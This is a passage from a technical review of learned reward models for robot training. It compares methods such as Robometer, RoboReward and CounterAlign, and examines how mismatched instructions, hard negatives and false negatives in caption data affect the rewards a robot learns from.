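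Even with all three kinds of pair, choosing the right task remains easier than judging quality. When Robometer chose between two videos in the new scenes, it was right 97.6% of the time if they showed different tasks and 82.5% if they showed attempts of different quality. GPT-5 mini, which received only the final frames, was right 65.1% and 55.5% of the time.

Learning from the labels also requires a capable model. Liang and colleagues enlarged the network from ReWiND to 500 million parameters and trained it with their own losses. Its rank correlation in the new scenes was 0.01, no better than guessing. Unlike Qwen3-VL, this network had not learned to process images and language together before the robot training.

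### The reward on a real robot

In the main robot experiment, an arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. Training started from π0, a general-purpose robot policy that succeeded in 20% of trials. The learning algorithm left π0 unchanged and learned to choose the random noise from which π0 generates its actions. The reward model also determined when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene.

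After about 40 minutes of practice, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials (85%) with Robometer's reward and 11 of 20 (55%) with RoboReward's. RoboReward had been trained to recognize failure mainly using deliberately mismatched instructions. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave its highest grade when the robot did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object. The attempt then ended early, and the robot learned the wrong behaviour. The advantage in this experiment therefore came at least partly from recognizing the right task rather than from judging more finely how well the robot did it.

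The two models also differ in training data and in the form of their output, since RoboReward grades a whole attempt at once. To check the effect of the data, Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer only on RoboReward's data. Its rank correlation in the new scenes was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size and 0.64 for the full Robometer. So most of the improvement in ranking came with the larger, more varied dataset.

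A separate simulation experiment gives more direct evidence that learning from failures produces a better reward. Policies trained from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave learned faster with the version of Robometer trained on failures than with the versions trained only on successes. The experiment used five training runs for each reward model.

### The argument for recording failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that good reward models for robots need data on bad behaviour. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, partly because failures can damage equipment and partly because researchers who train robots by imitation filter out failures. Tian and colleagues want laboratories and companies to keep and publish data from the failures that already happen in everyday testing.

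Tian and colleagues' evidence comes from RoboArena, where human evaluators scored several policies' attempts at the same task. They compared these rankings with those of three reward models: ReWiND, trained on Open X-Embodiment; GVL, which uses GPT-5 to estimate progress; and Dopamine, a vision-language model trained on progress labels. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, where guessing would give 50%.

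In one of their examples, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the rewards from all three models kept rising as the lid approached the table. In another video, nuts spilled outside the plate while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND continued to rise. Both robots were doing the task they had been given, so an instruction-matching score would probably not penalize the collision or the spill either.

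Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of typical mistakes made little difference. Adding videos of the mistakes improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing. For pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also showed how the reward should change from frame to frame.

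These examples were specific to each test task. Tian and colleagues drew the descriptions from the evaluators' comments on that task and used the evaluators' preferences to choose the example rewards. The experiment shows that a model judges a task better after receiving examples of how that task goes wrong. It doesn't show whether failures on some tasks help a model judge others. Robometer's results in new scenes are better evidence on that.

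The two projects are harder to reconcile on artificial failures. Tian and colleagues say that rewound videos cannot faithfully represent the mistakes a robot makes when it reacts to its own errors. Zhang and colleagues had preferred rewinding because collecting real failures burdens the people who make demonstrations. In Robometer's ablation, leaving out rewound videos reduced performance more than leaving out pairs of different quality. This shows that artificial failures are useful even when real ones are available, and Tian and colleagues themselves call for better ways of generating them. It doesn't show that one rewound video is more useful than one real failure, because rewinding can use any of the million trajectories, whereas far fewer belong to collections with failures.

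Tian and colleagues also answer several objections, including that vision-language models were already trained on plenty of accident footage from the internet. They reply that such footage rarely shows a robot or comes with a human judgment of what went wrong. Their results support this, since GPT-5 also overrated bad attempts.

Another objection is that measuring a reward model's uncertainty would take less effort than collecting failures. A robot could then discount a high reward for unfamiliar behaviour. Tian and colleagues respond that a model's rate of false approvals is very hard to estimate from successes alone. In the drawer example, if every recorded opening is clean, the data can't be used to check the model's score for a clumsy one.

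Some tasks might not need a learned reward. A programmer can write a formal rule that the lid must never touch the bowl, and a computer can check it. Tian and colleagues accept that such rules are easier to debug and need less data, but note that the rules have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world. They expect rules and learned rewards to work best together.

The remaining objection is that cameras miss much of what matters, such as force and touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people could judge these attempts accurately without such signals, so missing information cannot explain all the errors. This is convincing for a spill or a collision in plain view. But a weak grip may look exactly like a firm one until the object falls, and Liang and colleagues list the lack of such signals among Robometer's limitations.

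## Mismatched instructions written on purpose

Recordings of failures teach a model what a bad attempt at the right task looks like. Another way to get examples of failure is to pair a successful video with an instruction it doesn't match. Drawing that instruction at random from the dataset takes no extra work, but most random instructions are too easy to recognize as mismatches for the model to learn much about the words.

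### Easy and hard negatives

A negative is a pair that a model learns to treat as a failure. Suppose a video of someone opening a microwave is paired with a random instruction, "fold towel". A model can reject the pair because there is no towel, without knowing what folding looks like or how opening differs from closing. "Close microwave" is a hard negative, because the object is right and only the direction of the movement is wrong.

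Hard negatives also have more effect on training. Take a classifier like LOReL's, which estimates the probability R that a video fits an instruction. On a negative its loss is −log(1 − R). If R is a logistic function of the score, this loss pushes the score down with a strength equal to R. Suppose a half-trained classifier gives these estimates for the microwave video:

| Substitute instruction | R | Does the video carry it out? |
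|---|---|---|
| "fold towel" | 0.01 | No |
| "close microwave" | 0.60 | No |
| "open the microwave door" | 0.95 | Yes |

More examples like "fold towel" would barely change the model, while "close microwave" has sixty times the effect. The last instruction has the largest effect, but the model learns something false from it. The closer a substitute is to the true instruction, the more the model can learn from it, but the more likely the video is to show it being carried out. The loss treats all three rows as failures, so the third has to be excluded some other way.

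Random draws produce some hard negatives. For example, a DecisionNCE batch of 1,024 kitchen segments may well include several that involve a microwave. Hard negatives are rarer when a method draws only one other task at a time, as VLP does.

### Turning a success into a graded failure

In *RoboReward*, which appeared in January 2026, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues had language models write the substitutes. They wanted a reward model that watches a whole attempt and grades its final state:

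- 1: no change relevant to the goal
- 2: a small but insufficient change
- 3: good progress, but with a major requirement or several requirements unmet
- 4: one minor requirement missed
- 5: all requirements met

They chose grades over success-or-failure labels after an experiment in simulation showed that robots learned almost as fast from a learned progress score as from the true reward, but much more slowly from a learned success-or-failure label.

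Many of Lee and colleagues' videos came from Open X-Embodiment demonstrations, which are all successes and so provide no examples of the lower grades. In one video, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on a stove. Paired with the instruction "place pepper in the shelf", the video counts as partial progress, since the robot did move the pepper. It counts as a complete failure if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". Lee and colleagues call this the reverse of hindsight relabelling, which finds an instruction that makes a failure count as a success.

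The substitutes come from a sequence of model calls:

1. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second and the true instruction. It describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. GPT-5 mini plans four ways of falling short, one for each grade from 1 to 4, with each closer to success than the one before.
3. Qwen3, a small language model that receives only text, writes a command for each grade.
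4. GPT-5 mini checks the commands and grades against the video. If they are inconsistent, the process starts again.

The prompts include rules against new commands that the video still satisfies. A new command must not be "entailed by or easier than" the original. "Pick up the pepper" breaks this rule because the robot had to pick it up to put it in the pot. A new command also must not ask for something already true in the first frame. For grades 3 and 4, it must keep the original main object, so that the model has to attend to details such as where the object ends up.

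A second technique, clipping, keeps the instruction but shortens the video. Lee and colleagues cut each successful video at fixed early, middle and late points, and GPT-5 mini again checks the grades. If the pepper video stops while the gripper is still holding the pepper above the table, the clip no longer deserves a 5 for "put the pepper in the pot". Clipping therefore produces better and worse videos for the same instruction, which changing the instruction cannot do. But all the clips come from competent demonstrations, so none of them show the task being done clumsily.

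The training set has 45,072 examples. It also includes RoboArena attempts, whose human scores Lee and colleagues converted to the same five grades.

### A model's judgement in place of the pairing

Instruction matching treats a video captioned "open microwave" as a poor attempt at "take spoon" only because the captions differ. GPT-5 mini instead gives the pepper video a low grade for "place pepper in the shelf" by judging what the video shows, so the grade depends on the judge being right rather than on the exclusivity premise. Only the top grade still comes from the pairing, because Lee and colleagues give every Open X-Embodiment demonstration a 5 for its own instruction.

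The form of the label changes too. A grade has a fixed meaning, so unlike a Bradley–Terry score it can be compared across instructions.

This judge's task is easier than grading a robot's own attempts. It starts with a video that should show a success, has the true instruction, and chooses in advance how the new one should differ. But models can still accept an instruction that doesn't match the video. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that rewarded any movement, measured by pixel changes between frames, without pointing out the mismatch.

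To keep the model from agreeing too readily with the instruction, Memmel and colleagues use one model call to describe the video without being given the task, and a second to compare that description with the instruction. The final check in RoboReward has less protection against this problem because it receives the video, the new instruction and the proposed grade together.

Lee and colleagues accepted some noise in the training labels but were stricter with their test set, RoboRewardBench. One person checked each test example and discarded it if the grade was wrong. The screen also showed GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting the grade, which may have influenced the decision.

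### How much the generated negatives help

Lee and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct grades. They trained the version with 4 billion parameters on three sets of data:

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any generated negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

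Rewritten instructions lower the overall error from 1.450 to 1.075, and clipping lowers it further to 0.845. On RoboArena, where the failures are real and people graded them, the generated negatives make almost no difference.

The overall error weights 23 subsets equally, so RoboArena counts for about 4% of it despite supplying 1,000 of the 2,831 test episodes. The other subsets contain rewritten instructions and clips made by the same process as the training data. Without generated negatives, every Open X-Embodiment video in training has a grade of 5, so a model can learn to give a 5 whenever it recognizes a laboratory from that dataset. The drop in overall error from 1.450 to 0.845 is therefore evidence that the model learned to grade this kind of example, but much weaker evidence that it grades real failures better.

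Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures alone are too narrow, because they come from a single type of robot. This is plausible, but real failures from other robots would test it better.

They then used the version with 8 billion parameters to train a robot arm on two tasks in scenes it had not encountered during training. The success rates over 20 trials were:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
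|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's grades were good enough for the robot to learn from, and on the drawer task it came within two trials of its result with human rewards. But the experiment didn't include a reward model trained without the generated negatives, so it doesn't show how much those negatives contributed. In Liang and colleagues' later comparison, robots learned more from Robometer's reward than from RoboReward's.

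RoboReward led its own benchmark in January 2026, but newer models have since overtaken it. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, published new results in October:

| Rank | January 2026 | Error | October 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward, 8 billion | 0.665 | Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | RoboReward, 8 billion | 0.665 |
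| 4 | RoboReward, 4 billion | 0.845 | Kimi K3 | 0.682 |

Leng and colleagues took the RoboReward number from the original paper, so the test conditions may differ slightly. Flora-Rewarder learned partly from human labels of action quality. In November, Memmel and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra with their two-step prompts also beat RoboReward on this benchmark, but they did not compare it with Flora-Rewarder.

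A model that ranks whole attempts well may still miss the moments where they fail. GPT-6 Astra ranks real attempts in new scenes better than Flora-Rewarder does, with a rank correlation of 0.82 against 0.72. But in a separate test on 40 recordings of two-armed robots, GPT-6 Astra identified none of the moments that people had marked as failures, while Flora-Rewarder identified 53% of them.

### The right action on the wrong object

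RoboReward still rewards some near misses, even though it was trained on instructions deliberately written not to match the trajectory. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the instruction is to put an onion in a big pot, but the robot leaves the onion on the table and places an egg on the pot. The correct grade is 1, but the smaller RoboReward model gives a 4 and the larger one gives a 5.

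Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured how this kind of mistake affects a robot in training. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer. At first it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it pulled the upper drawer further open instead. After training on the larger RoboReward model's grades, success rose by 5.9 percentage points, but failures with the wrong drawer rose by 11.6. With the simulator's signal of task completion as the reward, the changes were 13.9 and 1.6 points.

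Luo and colleagues explain that most early failures achieve little and score low. Opening the wrong drawer scores well above those failures, so training makes it more common, even if opening the right drawer scores higher still. Someone watching only the success rate would see it improve and miss this problem.

They found the same effect with Robometer and tested a remedy on it. Before scoring an attempt, they re-rendered its frames so that every object not named in the instruction appeared in its starting position. The robot then got no credit for moving the wrong drawer. Success rose by 14.1 points, while failures with the wrong drawer rose by only 1.9 points.

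The prompts behind RoboReward's training data may contribute to the problem. The rubric assigns a score of 1 when the robot handles the wrong object. But the instructions for the final check are to reject an example if the main object in the command does not match the one in the video. If applied strictly, this rule would remove many examples of the right action on the wrong object, which are the ones the model needs. This explanation is based on the wording of the prompts, and no experiment has tested it.

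### Substitutes within a similarity band

Calling a language model several times for every video is slow. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses substitutes from the instructions already in the dataset. It keeps a substitute only if its similarity to the original lies between two thresholds, because a less similar instruction would be too easy to recognize as a mismatch and a more similar one might fit the video.

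The similarity doesn't depend on the wording. The method works with short stretches of robot action, and compares each stretch with everything recorded under the other instruction:

similarity = the largest value of (similarity of the observations × similarity of the actions)

The method measures the similarity of the observations as the cosine between their embeddings. For the actions, it computes a cosine at each time step and multiplies the results, so small differences compound quickly. Over ten steps, a cosine of 0.99 at every step gives 0.90, while a cosine of 0.90 gives 0.35.

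The LIBERO data, for example, include demonstrations of putting a bottle on a rack and of putting it in a cabinet. While the arm reaches for the bottle, the two look nearly identical, so their similarity is close to 1 and the method doesn't use the cabinet instruction as a negative. Once the arm turns towards the rack, the actions differ and the similarity can fall into the band. The same substitute instruction can therefore serve as a negative for one part of a recording but not another. Two wordings of the same task, such as "open the left drawer" and "open left drawer", should also score too high to become negatives, because their recordings look alike.

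Taken literally, however, the formula could treat pulling a drawer open as identical to pushing it shut, even though this mismatch is one of the most useful to learn from. Exactly opposite movements have a cosine of −1 at every step, and the product of those cosines is 1 when the number of steps is even.

Kondoh and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to separate the original pairs from the mismatched ones. They also make mismatches by keeping the instruction and replacing the actions. When they replace both, the new pair may happen to match well, so they treat these pairs as unlabelled, a mixture of matches and mismatches. The reward combines this discriminator's output with that of a second one, which learns to distinguish the demonstrators' actions from the policy's. The policy then learns only from the existing recordings.

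They tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the LIBERO tasks after training, for example by moving the objects or altering the task. The starting point was π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy. Averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, the success rates were:

| Training | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without mismatches | 37.5% | 31.3% |
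| With mismatched pairs | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| And a penalty for overconfident discriminator outputs | 41.0% | 35.8% |
| And ambiguous pairs as unlabelled data | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Full method | 40.8% | 41.0% |

Most of the gain with moved objects comes from reinforcement learning without mismatches. With changed tasks, where the words matter more, adding mismatched pairs alone raises success by only half a point. The larger gains come from penalizing overconfidence and adding the ambiguous pairs as unlabelled data. Each group's success rate comes from 100 trials, so differences of a few points may be chance. The experiment has no version with randomly drawn substitutes, so it does not test the effect of the similarity band.

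On a real two-armed robot with four tasks, average success was 63%, compared with 48% for π0.5 trained by imitation. The extra networks increase the number of parameters in training from about 3.4 billion to 12.7 billion, but the policy that runs on the robot stays the same size.

### New instructions with new actions

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model to write instructions that the robot was not following, but treats them as examples to imitate. The aim is to stop policies from ignoring language. If every picture of a chest of drawers comes with the instruction "open the drawer", a policy can learn what to do from the picture alone. If the same scene comes with several instructions that require different actions, the policy has to use the instruction to choose the right one.

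For example, where a robot turned right into a hallway, Gemini 2.5 Pro might propose going to a door on the left and give the simple command "turn left". A smaller policy trained to follow such commands then generates the movement. For a robot arm told to put corn in a pot, the new instruction might be to put the corn on a nearby plate.

This method relies on the pairing premise, because the new movement has to carry out the new instruction, but it never has to decide that a video fails an instruction. Eleven people checked a sample of the navigation data and judged about 70% of the new pairs correct. A common fault was a movement that would probably have ended in a collision.

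Even so, the extra data helped. Over 27 navigation tasks, the policy succeeded in 68 of 135 trials, compared with 23 for the same policy without the new instructions. This is a gain of 33 percentage points, although Glossop and colleagues report 27%.

The new instructions helped the robot arm mainly when there were other objects on the table. With only the relevant objects present, the two policies succeeded in 35 and 32 of 60 trials. With distracting objects added, the policy trained without the new instructions fell to 19. The other policy's results for the six tasks add up to 32, although the published total is 35. This pattern is expected if the new instructions taught the policy to use the words, since the task is often obvious when the table is uncluttered.

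## Trajectories that serve several goals about equally well

RoboReward and CounterAlign try to avoid pairing a video with a substitute instruction that it also carries out. Plain instruction matching has no such safeguard. It relies on the exclusivity premise, which holds that trajectories recorded under other instructions serve a given instruction less well. When the premise fails, a good trajectory becomes a false negative and loses a comparison it should have tied or won.

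The premise can fail in three ways:

- Paraphrase: two instructions name the same task, such as "open microwave" and "open the microwave".
- Containment: one task happens in the course of another. In a video captioned "take spoon", the cook may also close the drawer.
- Two goals at once: carrying a cup from the table to the sink carries out both "clear the table" and "put the cup in the sink".

The first two examples come from the appendix to DecisionNCE, where Li and colleagues discuss them only briefly. The damage differs a good deal between the three cases.

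### The same task in other words

Suppose narrators in a dataset choose arbitrarily between "open microwave" and "open the microwave", and half use each. For each instruction, the labels rank videos with that exact caption above videos with the other. If a model treats the two sentences as equivalent, these labels contradict each other, and the best fit is a tie. A tie is also correct, so the false labels don't distort the final ranking.

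Differences in wording harm the learned preferences if they correlate with something visible in the videos. EPIC-KITCHENS narrators described their own cooking, so a particular phrasing can easily be tied to one kitchen. Suppose the captions "open microwave" and "open the microwave" are equally common, but 90% of the "open microwave" videos come from kitchen 1 and 10% from kitchen 2, with the shares reversed for "open the microwave". Under "open microwave", the best fit then ranks a video from kitchen 1 above one from kitchen 2 with a probability of 0.9, even if both show the door being opened equally well, because the model has learned which narrator uses which phrase.

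Large batches contain many false negatives. If opening a microwave makes up 1% of the data, a batch of 1,024 segments holds about ten others that show the same task as the matched one. A perfect model would give all eleven the same high score and everything else a negligible one. The matched segment's share would then be at most

1 / 11 = 0.09

and the loss could not fall below log 11, or 2.40. DecisionNCE's bounded scores already keep the share lower than this if its training used no temperature.

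A low ceiling is not a problem in itself. When a segment is the match, training raises its score in proportion to the missing share, 10/11. The same segment is a false negative in ten other comparisons, each of which lowers its score in proportion to 1/11. These changes cancel, so the tie is stable.

The false negatives do the most harm by weakening what the model learns from hard negatives. Suppose the batch also contains a video of someone closing the microwave, which scores one point below the eleven openings. If the denominator contained only this video and the match, the video's share would be e⁻¹ / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.27, and training would push its score down with that strength. Adding the ten false negatives to the denominator reduces the share to 0.03 and makes the push about eight times weaker, even though the model most needs this example to learn the difference between opening and closing.

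*Show Me* (2025) reports that the roughly 90,000 segments of EPIC-KITCHENS-100 have only 20,000 different narrations. If every narration were equally common, a random batch of 1,024 segments would contain about 26 pairs with identical captions. The actual number is higher because some narrations are more common than others, and this count excludes paraphrases.

Robot data can be far more repetitive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robota-Embed*, built a test for a model that retrieves useful recordings for a robot. They took 800 episodes and 2,000 clips from each of four datasets:

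| Dataset | Different instructions in 800 episodes | Average number of clips sharing a clip's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DROID (robot arm) | 800 | 2.7 |
| EgoDex (human hands) | 591 | 4.1 |
| LIBERO (simulated arm) | 39 | 54.5 |
| RoboMIND (two-armed robot) | 5 | 473.6 |

The counts in the last column include clips from the same episode, which account for all of the DROID figure. In the RoboMIND data, any given clip shares its instruction with almost a quarter of the clips. A batch of 1,024 drawn from such data would contain about 240 false negatives for each matched segment, so the matched segment's share could be at most 0.004.

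### A task inside another task

In the "take spoon" video, the cook also closes a drawer, but for the instruction "close drawer", this video is wrongly labeled worse than every video with that caption. The reverse label is correct, because a video that shows only a drawer closing is worse for "take spoon", so there is no opposite error to cancel the first.

The best fit is therefore worse than for a paraphrase. If no narrator ever captions such a video "close drawer", it never wins a comparison under that instruction, so its optimal score is the lowest possible, the same as for a video of someone folding a towel.

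A real network doesn't go that far, because it tends to give similar scores to similar images. Li and colleagues plotted their model's score for the spoon video under the instruction "open drawer". The score fell during the video, as it should, because the drawer was closing. They conclude that the model recognizes such sub-tasks without annotation.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't resolve the concern about the false labels, which compare this video with others. The plot compares only earlier and later moments of one video, so the spoon video could show the right trend and still score well below a plain video of a drawer closing.

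Cutting videos into random segments makes containment worse. If the cook closes the drawer after taking the spoon, a late segment may show only the drawer closing. DecisionNCE favours late images as goals, so these images have an outsized influence on what the model learns about taking spoons.

### One trajectory, two goals

The cup example needs some numbers. Suppose the dataset contains 200 videos, half captioned "clear the table" and half "put the cup in the sink":

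| What happens to the cup | "clear the table" | "put the cup in the sink" | All videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table to shelf | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Table to sink | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Counter to sink | 0 | 50 | 50 |

When the cup starts on the table, a trajectory that moves it to the shelf and one that moves it to the sink follow the instruction "clear the table" equally well, because both leave the table clear. The correct preference label for this pair is a tie.

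Each comparison under this instruction draws its winner from the 100 videos with that caption and its loser from all 200. A shelf video beats a table-to-sink video with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. The reverse happens with probability ½ × ¼ = ⅛. Among comparisons of these two kinds of video, the shelf video therefore wins

¼ / (¼ + ⅛) = ⅔

of the time. The general formula for the optimal score gives the same answer, with the shelf videos log 2, or about 0.69, ahead.

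When both videos are captioned "clear the table", each kind wins ⅛ of the time. The error comes entirely from table-to-sink videos captioned "put the cup in the sink". Under "clear the table", these videos can lose but never win, which accounts for the extra ⅛.

The result doesn't depend on how common the overlap is. If only one video in a hundred under each caption went from table to sink, the probability would still be ⅔. When overlap is rare, the error matters less often, but it is just as large.

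The error grows with the number of videos recorded under the other goals. If "put the cup in the sink" were nine times as common as "clear the table", the shelf video would win 91% of the time. A trajectory also scores lower for each goal when it serves more goals. If one kind of trajectory served four equally common instructions, a trajectory that served only one of them would beat it 80% of the time under that instruction.

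Methods that compare only videos with different captions, such as VLP's between-task labels and Robometer's different-task pairs, do worse still. Under the instruction "clear the table", a shelf video would win every comparison with a table-to-sink video.

More data doesn't help, because no caption records that the other 50 sink videos also cleared the table. With 200 videos, the share of wins in training might differ from ⅔ by chance, and with two million it would be almost exactly ⅔, which is still the wrong answer. A larger network would only fit that answer more closely. By contrast, when a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time, their labels still favour the better trajectory, and collecting more of them makes the order clearer.

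The ⅔ depends only on how many videos have each caption, so it would be the same whether or not people minded the side effect. One could still defend the preference for the shelf. Perhaps narrators choose their words for a reason, and a cup in the sink isn't quite what people mean by a clear table. Side effects can also be unwelcome, since a robot told to close a drawer shouldn't take out a spoon as well. In those cases, the trajectory that does both things is worse.

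### How much false negatives matter in practice

Li and colleagues mention the two microwave captions among their method's limitations. They write that they "observe good robustness to these noisy samples", as earlier work had, but they give no measurement. Their experiments vary the encoder and the number of demonstrations but not the number of false negatives, so their only evidence for robustness is that the trained model works better than the baselines.

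They also say that cleaning the data might take enormous human effort. Much of that work has already been done for paraphrases. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 sorts its narrations into 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes, which would group "open microwave" with "open the microwave". DecisionNCE trains quickly enough that retraining it on the merged captions would be a practical test.

Researchers who work on text-based video search have worried about this problem for longer. In *On Semantic Similarity in Video Retrieval*, Wray, Doughty and Damen (2021) pointed out that captioners normally see only the video they are describing, so a caption can't record which other videos it would fit. They found many captions in the test data that described a video as well as its official caption did, and considered marking every relevant caption by hand unachievable. A recent survey, *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric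 Video* (2026), calls the assumption that each caption matches exactly one video "simply false".

The clearest false-negative rates come from training on still images. *FALCON* (Kim, Shim and Lee, 2025) used an existing image–text model to detect false negatives in training batches. Filling batches with the most similar examples available raised the false-negative rate substantially, while with less similar examples the rate fell as training went on. Some earlier methods pick the most similar examples and then filter out likely false negatives, but with a badly chosen filter threshold, up to 60% of the remaining negatives were false. The paper also shows true matches to which the detector gave low scores.

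Missing matches also distort test results. COCO, a standard image collection, lists five captions per image as correct, although many others fit. In *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026), a method for finding images from text raised the rate of correct first results by 10.2, 8.0 and 7.6 percentage points with three encoders. With a more complete set of correct answers, the gains were 7.8, 4.8 and 4.8 points. The second test used fewer queries, so the added answers may not explain the whole difference.

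None of these figures is about rewards for robots. Ranking one good video above an equally good one does little harm in a search engine, but a robot trained with that ranking as its reward will drift towards the favoured version and may stop using an equally good way of doing the task.

### Merging captions

One remedy for paraphrases is to treat all videos of the same task as matches. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a contrastive loss that similarly treats all photographs of the same bird species as matches. If a batch contains ten photographs of one species, each gets a target share of one tenth, instead of one photograph getting the whole share.

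A shared target changes nothing when the captions are identical word for word. The ordinary loss already makes each of the ten segments the match in turn, so the ten losses add up to the same total with or without shared targets. A shared target helps when the captions differ in wording, because it stops the model from using the wording to separate the captions. In both cases, the duplicates stay in the denominator and still weaken the push against hard negatives.

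A loss that scores each pair separately has no shared denominator, so any number of pairs in a batch can count as matches. *FaNe* (2025) uses such a loss for this reason. LOReL's yes-or-no classifier has the same advantage, as long as someone identifies the duplicates.

Identifying these trajectories takes some judgement. EgoNCE, a training loss for head-camera video covered in the survey, treats clips with related verbs or nouns as matches. A rule of this kind has to require both a related verb and a related noun, because if a shared noun were enough, "open microwave" and "close microwave" would count as the same task.

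Similarity can also be a matter of degree. *Learning video retrieval models with relevance-aware online mining* (2022) defines the relevance of one caption to another as

½ × (shared verb classes / all verb classes + shared noun classes / all noun classes)

where "all" means all the classes that occur in either caption. Synonyms belong to the same class, so "sunflower" and "helianthus" count as one noun. The formula gives these values for the kitchen captions:

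| Captions | Relevance |
|---|---|
| "open microwave" and "open the microwave" | 1 |
| "open microwave" and "close microwave" | 0.5 |
| "open microwave" and "open drawer" | 0.5 |
| "take spoon" and "close drawer" | 0 |

Using these numbers as soft labels would be a mistake for robots, because undoing a task would earn half credit. A cutoff above 0.5 avoids this, since only the first row then counts as a match. Wray and colleagues also got better results from a cutoff than from a loss that used the degrees directly.

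No cutoff can fix the last row, because its captions have nothing in common even though the spoon video shows a drawer closing. The same is true of "clear the table" and "put the cup in the sink". Comparing captions finds paraphrases, but the other two kinds of overlap are visible only in the videos.

### Labelling ties as ties

In the cup example, labeling the right pairs "equal" would remove the error. If the extra ⅛ of comparisons, in which a shelf video beats a sink video with the other caption, became ties, each kind of video would win as often as it lost, and the two scores would be equal.

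The Bradley–Terry loss already accepts ties as a label of ½, which is how VLP uses them. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, go further and give ties a probability of their own. Their model adds a margin α. For trajectories A and B with scores a and b,

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^(b + α))

and the tie gets whatever probability is left over after A's and B's chances of winning. With α = log 2, or 0.69, two equal scores mean a probability of one third each for A winning, B winning and a tie. If A scores 2 points more than B, the probabilities are 0.79, 0.06 and 0.15.

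An option is now likely to be the clear winner only if its score leads by more than the margin, and a tied pair stops changing the model once its two scores are equal. Guo and colleagues tested this on language models, using training sets of 20,000 pairs of answers in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. Models trained this way predicted preferences more accurately than models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that must treat one answer in every pair as the winner.

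Their ties were easy to find because GPT-4 had already graded the answers, and equal grades counted as ties. Captions have no such grades, so a person or a model has to watch a sink video and notice that it also clears the table. Once those videos are identified, the ordinary label of ½ would also fix the cup example, so the form of the loss is a smaller problem than finding the ties.

### Several instructions for one trajectory

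Another way to record the missing fact is to give a video more than one instruction. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated kitchen robots, describing the same episodes at the level of the whole task, each subtask and each single movement. Moving an apple into a bowl, for example, includes reaching for the apple, grasping it and lifting it. Each piece has four descriptions, ranging from a terse command to an account of where the object starts and ends.

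This deals well with containment, because the drawer closing after the spoon would be a separate piece with its own caption. The movements were fairly easy to separate automatically using the gripper's opening and closing and the arm's motion, which produced 27,113 pieces from 4,100 episodes. The descriptions took more care, with consistency checks, screening by a vision-language model and human review of the objects' identities. Policies trained on all the descriptions followed changing instructions best, but the project didn't use the descriptions to train a reward.

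Even complete captions don't automatically fix the two-goals problem. Suppose all 100 table-to-sink videos now carry both instructions, so "clear the table" has 50 shelf videos and 100 sink videos. If the method draws losers evenly from the 200 videos, the sink videos make up two thirds of the winners and half of the losers, while the shelf videos make up one third of the winners and one quarter of the losers. The ratio of winner share to loser share is 4/3 for both, so the scores tie, as they should.

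But DecisionNCE draws its batches from pairs of a segment and a caption. There are now 300 such pairs, and the sink videos appear in 200 of them. The sink videos make up two thirds of both the winners and the losers, a ratio of 1. The shelf videos make up one third of the winners and one sixth of the losers, a ratio of 2. The shelf video still wins ⅔ of the time. Each sink video gets a second chance to win, but it also appears twice in the pool of losers.

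The extra captions help only if the method uses them to decide which videos mismatch an instruction. Once a sink video has the caption "clear the table", the method should no longer treat it as a mismatch for that instruction.

### Leaving doubtful pairs out

A method can also label a pair a mismatch only when there is positive evidence of one. In Robota-Embed, Liu and colleagues don't count a pair as a mismatch just because its parts come from different clips. A language model breaks each instruction into an operation and the objects involved, and fixed rules then check for a conflict, such as the same objects with a different operation, or the same operation on a different kind of object. The loss excludes pairs that are compatible, uncertain or possibly duplicates.

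This removes the duplicates from the denominator, which restores the full push against the hard negatives. "Open microwave" and "close microwave" share an object but differ in the operation, so they remain a useful mismatch. The rules again fail when goals overlap in ways the words don't show. "Take spoon" and "close drawer" differ in both the operation and the object, so the rules treat them as a clear conflict, and the spoon video would still be a false negative.

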